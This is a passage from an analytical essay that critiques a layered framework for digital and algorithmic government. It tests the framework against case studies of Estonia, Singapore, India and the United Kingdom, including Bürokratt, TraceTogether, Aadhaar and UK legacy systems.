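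Better models help less when the right records are missing or when officials aren't allowed to combine them. Estonia's Bürokratt is a network of chatbots that answer general questions on the websites of public bodies. Experts told the Commissioner's Office that it can't make automated decisions because it can't use data from several institutions. Data protection law is at least part of the obstacle, since it requires data to stay with the public body that collected it, which prevents ministries from pooling it in a central hub.

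A World Bank team built a machine-learning model for the Greek employment service and found that it predicted the length of unemployment well, but assembling good data was still one of the three main hurdles. A general-purpose model might clean up messy records faster than this specialised one, but it could not recover a job history that nobody had recorded. Constraint propagation thus seems to be weakening for problems with formats and interfaces, but not for problems with the content of the records or the right to use them.

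### Who controls the computers

Governments that use AI to work around old systems often rely on companies' models and computers. If one cloud provider hosted a state's identity system, its analysts' data, its benefits algorithm and its app, an outage or a steep price rise would affect all four layers at once, without spreading through any of the eight links between them.

Engin and her co-authors discuss private power in their success factors and constraints, but only one layer at a time, and they place AI companies outside the framework's core. A government that looked for its weak points by following the links between layers could miss a supplier that all the layers share.

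In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), Engin and colleagues point out that AI runs on data, cloud services, computing power and hardware supply chains that private firms often control. They argue that a state which governs with algorithms while depending on this private infrastructure has secured neither the ability nor the legitimacy to govern. They define digital sovereignty as enforceable accountability over infrastructure, and don't demand that states own all of it. The state must also be able to write its requirements into contracts and check suppliers' claims, or it will lose control before the system is running.

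### From integration to accountability

The 2026 paper grew out of the Digital Statecraft Academy's *The Digital Statecraft Manifesto v1.0* (2025), which argued for training leaders to govern with data and AI. "Digital statecraft" is the Academy's term for effective and legitimate government in a world of algorithms. The Academy's *The 10 Principles of Digital Statecraft* (2026), a workshop presentation from February, still used the phrase "systemic integration by design". By July the corresponding principle was systemic coherence, which requires traceable accountability.

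The change of name fits a change of emphasis. Engin and her 2026 co-authors still cite ASA for the idea that the layers enable one another in both directions, but for the structure they now draw on modular software and David Parnas's pioneering work in that field, in which independent components work together through clear interfaces. This answers most of the objection to the stack, because modules don't need a bottom layer. It also eases the tension between independence and interdependence, since the parts can stay separate as long as accountability isn't lost between them.

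Bürokratt shows the difference. On ASA's list of links, data that can't move between institutions looks like a bottleneck. Under systemic coherence, it may be what the 2026 paper calls designed separation, because the law keeps the data apart, each institution owns and is responsible for its own chatbot, and the network passes a question on to the right one. The separation still makes the service less convenient for people.

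The 2026 paper also covers levels of government, which the four layers leave out. Scotland and Wales, for example, run their own health services, while the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules for any AI those services use. Engin and colleagues argue that the level of government with the mandate for a service must have authority over any AI system used in it, even if another level built the system.

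The objections about minimum capability still apply, because the 2026 paper sets no thresholds for the layers. It also states constraint propagation more strongly than before, saying that failures at any point spread "across the whole". The paper is conceptual and has no data to support this claim, and the counsellors who carried on without OTT's scores are a small piece of evidence against it.

An auditor can at least check accountability in a single system. In 2024 OTT's links mostly worked, in that the registers supplied the model with data and its scores reached the counsellors. But the Commissioner's Office found that the Fund had no way to tell clients that AI had contributed to a decision, and no specific rules for disputing a decision on that ground. The Fund had considered showing people their own results but decided against it because it was unsure how the results would affect them.

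## What the four country cases show

The audit of OTT covered one chain of links in one agency. For evidence about whole states, Engin and colleagues compare Estonia, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. They looked for countries with well-documented systems in several layers, and sought a mix of regions and styles of government. In each country, they examined the technology in each layer, how the state governs it and what resulted.

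The comparison looks backwards. Although Engin and colleagues call the national systems "ASA implementations", all four countries built them before ASA existed. These are the verdicts side by side:

| Country | DPI | DfP | AG | GovTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Robust | Comprehensive | Sophisticated | Strong |
| Singapore | No weakness named | No weakness named | No weakness named | No weakness named |
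| India | Strong | Underdeveloped | Weak safeguards | Strong |
| United Kingdom | Fragmented | Mixed | No separate verdict | Strong |

### Estonia

Estonia is the model case, and its foundation is X-Road and the data embassies. Because agencies share records, people should have to give the state each piece of information only once. The tax authority fills in people's returns in advance, and a court system sorts and routes cases under judges' oversight. Foreigners can get an Estonian digital identity through the e-Residency programme.

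Engin and colleagues write that Estonia "claims" to deliver 100% of government services digitally, as of December 2024. They are right to be cautious, because the figure describes how many services are available online. A form that hardly anyone can complete counts the same as a tax return that most people finish in minutes.

They also describe a "virtuous cycle", in which strong infrastructure made it possible to experiment with services, and the new services led to better infrastructure. The first half is easy to believe, but they give no example of a service that made Estonia change its infrastructure. e-Residency might be one, since Estonia had to issue identities to people abroad, but they don't trace what changed as a result.

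Their praise for Estonia's oversight is harder to accept. They write, without citing a source, that Estonia's algorithmic systems include human oversight. But auditors of OTT, one of their own examples, found clear gaps in its safeguards.

The newest Estonian evidence concerns Bürokratt, a network of chatbots. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, describe it as an assistant built on decades of interoperable infrastructure. This fits the idea that early investment in the foundation brings benefits later, although data protection law still limits what the chatbots can do with that infrastructure. In a University of Tartu thesis, França (2026) examines how democratically legitimate Bürokratt's governance was between 2020 and 2025. The ASA paper's account of Estonia is mostly an inventory of what each layer contains, and such an inventory can't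 answer that question.

### Singapore

Singapore's government coordinates its digital work centrally and employs its own engineers, many of them in an agency called GovTech. It has a national digital identity, a shared set of software components and a network of sensors across the city. The tax authority's system assesses the risk of each case and routes it accordingly. Engin and colleagues attribute Singapore's success to central coordination and to developing expertise inside government.

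The four country cases report no problems in any layer, which is surprising because one of their examples is TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing system during the pandemic. Ministers had assured the public that its data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and Parliament then restricted this to serious offences. The technology worked, but the rules for using the data did not match what ministers had told the public. ASA is supposed to reveal this kind of gap between technology and governance.

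On 22 January 2026, Singapore released a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, considered it the only formal framework of its kind at the time and noted that neither the European Union nor the United States had one. The framework covers systems that use AI agents to plan over several steps towards a goal, though it states that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

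Singapore's early publication of its framework supports the favourable view of its coordination. It is also an exception to Engin and colleagues' finding that governance struggles to keep up with technology. But the framework is voluntary guidance, and publishing it early doesn't show how well Singapore's own agencies supervise their AI agents.

### India

India's foundation consists of Aadhaar, which identifies people by biometrics such as fingerprints, and India Stack, a set of shared tools for identity checks, documents, payments and consent to share data. Over 1.3 billion Indians have an Aadhaar number, according to Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025). Engin and colleagues put the volume of UPI, India's instant payment system, at more than 10 billion payments a month, and it passed 20 billion in August 2025.

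The middle layers look much weaker. Inconsistent rules for collecting and sharing data limit analysis across sectors, and the state introduced algorithms for benefits and eligibility without matching rules on transparency and oversight. Engin and colleagues conclude that the strong outer layers still delivered significant value.

This partly conflicts with their advice that a government needs a minimum in every layer. They respond that India sensibly put digital access and financial inclusion first, but that the neglected layers create risks later, as automation spreads faster than safeguards. They expect more advanced AI to make this worse.

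Aadhaar's history doesn't fit this answer very well, because some of the worst harms came early. Phenomenal World cites research on one state where the introduction of Aadhaar cut more than 1.5 million people off from their food rations, at least temporarily, and reports that the worst cases ended in starvation. Many such failures can start in the foundation. If someone's records don't match or a fingerprint reader malfunctions, she may lose her rations even if no sophisticated algorithm is involved.

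Welfare was also the system's original purpose. Raghunath (2026), in *Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)*, traces it to a 2006 project to identify families below the poverty line, and says critics objected to imposing it on a population with poor digital connectivity. If an identity system makes it easy to open a bank account but cuts some of the poorest people off from food, a single verdict for the layer hides that it is strong for one purpose and weak for another.

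The lack of safeguards extends to the foundation, beyond the middle layers where Engin and colleagues locate it. According to Phenomenal World, the organisation that runs UPI also acts partly as a regulator, largely escapes public oversight and isn't subject to India's right-to-information laws.

UPI's success also has causes outside the four layers. In November 2016 the government banned 500- and 1,000-rupee notes overnight, removing 86% of the value of the currency in circulation. Phenomenal World treats the government's promotion of UPI, including this ban, as the most dramatic step towards wide use of India Stack. The ban gave people a strong reason to try digital payments, whatever the quality of the infrastructure. Good infrastructure presumably helped to keep them as users.

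### The United Kingdom

Britain has well-designed digital services that run on poor systems. Engin and colleagues praise GOV.UK, the single website for central government, along with its design standards and the reforms that made it easier for public bodies to buy technology. They also quote the government's admission that it depends on decades-old systems with "crumbling foundations". When they wrote, the government's catalogue listed 241 APIs from 34 departments, but that count doesn't show which important systems still lack one.

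In January 2025 the UK government merged several digital bodies, including the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, into a larger Government Digital Service. Engin and colleagues see this as a shift towards central coordination that could reduce fragmentation.

Later findings mostly support their view of the foundation. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), outdated and insecure systems are common across the public sector and make it harder to connect services. Public Finance's *Legacy systems and data issues undermining financial management* (2026) reported that the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, warned the same month that old systems and poor data were hampering financial management across government.

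The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* shows how the problem affects services. A person may have a National Insurance number, a taxpayer reference and an NHS number. Even after she has proved who she is, each service must find the right record for her, and differences between the systems make it hard to link her records. The government plans to introduce a digital ID by the end of the current Parliament, but it won't solve this problem by itself.

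The government's response to the committee in October 2026 revealed another bottleneck. The government said it could not publish annual figures for spending on digital transformation because its financial systems don't allow it, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Old systems therefore make it hard for the government to track what it spends on replacing them. The government also promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for setting up a taskforce on legacy systems, so much of the repair work has yet to be done.

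The verdict on services needs more qualification. Between 2022 and 2025 the government tried to raise a majority of its 75 most critical services to a defined "great" standard. PublicTechnology's *Great services drive had limited progress NAO report finds* (2025) reported that auditors found limited progress and a poor understanding of what services cost. Good design standards and shared components have evidently not been enough to make the most important services consistently good. This is compatible with the bottleneck claim, but it makes Britain a weaker example of a country whose services have moved far ahead.

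The United Kingdom is still the case that best fits constraint propagation, but weak foundations are only part of the explanation. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also blames shortages of skilled people, inflated promises of savings and dependence on a few large suppliers. One of its main complaints is that the government has a vision but no clear plan to deliver it. The government had published a digital strategy in January 2026, which Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (2026) calls a roadmap, but the committee wanted it to include overall measures of progress.

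The same mixture of causes appears in a programme to replace departments' separate back-office systems with shared ones. The Treasury has committed £1.15 billion since 2021, and 16 departments intend to join, according to the National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026). *NAO warns shared services strategy may fall short of promised benefits* (Horton, 2026) reports that auditors doubted the programme would deliver its full benefits, because of uncertain commitment from departments, funding pressure and integration problems. Better interfaces would help with integration, but they would do little for a department that can't afford to join. ASA doesn't provide a way to work out how much each cause contributes.

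### Why the cases don't validate the framework

Engin and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that the cases "validate" the framework's systemic nature and that the variety of paths "confirms" its flexibility. It is hard to see what result would have counted against ASA. Estonia does well with strong layers and Britain struggles with a weak foundation, and both results support interdependence. India has a weak middle but still gets a lot of value, which supports "progressive maturity", the principle that layers may develop at different speeds.

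The selection of countries adds to the problem. All four had built systems in several layers, so the cases include no country with, say, a good identity system and little else. They also include no outright failure. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have been a useful addition because it could have shown how little good infrastructure helps when the decision process is bad. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme spread people's yearly tax income evenly over fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported when claiming benefits, and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of them. Agencies could exchange the data well, but the method was unlawful and the scheme had removed most human checks.

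Estonia and Singapore also have other advantages. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and had relatively few old computer systems to replace after regaining independence in 1991. Singapore is a single city with a powerful central government. These circumstances might explain much of the success that Engin and colleagues attribute to integration between layers. A comparison of four countries that differ in so many ways can't show which explanation is right.

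One of the paper's general findings doesn't match its assessments of individual countries. Engin and colleagues conclude that data for policy and algorithmic government are less developed "across most cases". But they criticize data for policy only in India and, less severely, in Britain, and they criticize algorithmic government only in India. They don't assess Britain's algorithmic government separately, but mention a few systems, such as one that sorts visa applications by complexity, and then state that this layer advanced ahead of the infrastructure.

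They could have checked such judgments with their own maturity indicators, but they don't score any of the four countries on them. The API count for Britain comes closest, but they give no matching figure for the other three. The case studies contain few numbers, and these measure things like the availability of services or the volume of payments. None measures whether a public decision became fairer or more accurate.

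Without scores, the descriptions of the countries are inconsistent. Britain's path is "top-down" in the discussion of development paths but "middle-out" in the case study. Singapore develops its layers in parallel in that discussion but in sequence in its case study. The difference matters because a minister who wanted to copy Singapore would need to know whether to build the layers together or one after another.

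The sources also differ in how critical they are. For Britain, Engin and colleagues could use a government review that was frank about the state's failings, and for India they cite academic critics. But many of the details about Estonia and Singapore come from those governments' own websites. Some of the apparent gap between the two pairs of countries may therefore reflect this difference in sources.

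Better evidence is hard to find. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, only 10 of 36 member countries report any measurement of the impact of AI in government, and only 6 have an open register of algorithms. Parazzoli and Monge cite a review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, most of which didn't specify the system they studied. The ASA paper names its systems but rarely explains what technology they use, so it is hard to know whether a lesson from an older program that routes tax cases also applies to an AI agent.

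Engin and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested ASA mainly by looking back at existing cases, and they call for studies that follow countries over time. They also used the cases to revise the framework, proposing to build governance into every layer, so the same cases can't independently test the revised version. The cases still illustrate ASA fairly well, because the four layers provide a common way to describe very different states and draw attention to real weaknesses in Britain and India.

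### Uptake

Independent work that uses ASA seems rare. Zahnoiko's theoretical article in Ukrainian, *Теоретичні засади GovTech-комунікацій в системі публічного управління* (2025), applies the framework to communication between government and citizens, which algorithms increasingly handle. Zahnoiko states some of the framework's claims more strongly than the original does. Engin and colleagues write that weak foundations "often" constrain what higher layers can do, whereas Zahnoiko writes that limits in one layer inevitably block the layers above. Later in the article, Zahnoiko expands ASA as "Algorithmic Service Architecture" and describes the state as a network of human and artificial agents.

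Zahnoiko also writes that use of ASA is spreading among public bodies in leading countries. But the article's account of ASA in practice covers the same four countries, and analysing a country with a framework doesn't show that the country has adopted it.

If a government had adopted ASA, a ministry might cite it in its strategy, score itself on the indicators or plan its budget across the four layers. No government seems to have done any of these. The British merger of January 2025 fits ASA's approach, but it came before the paper. The 2026 paper by Engin and colleagues builds on ASA, but all four of ASA's authors helped write it, so it isn't independent support.

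Independent criticism seems just as scarce, and nobody appears to have published a test of the framework on a new country. Ukraine would be a good first choice because Engin and colleagues did not use it to develop and refine ASA, and Parazzoli and Monge report that its Diia.AI assistant already carries out government services through a chat interface.
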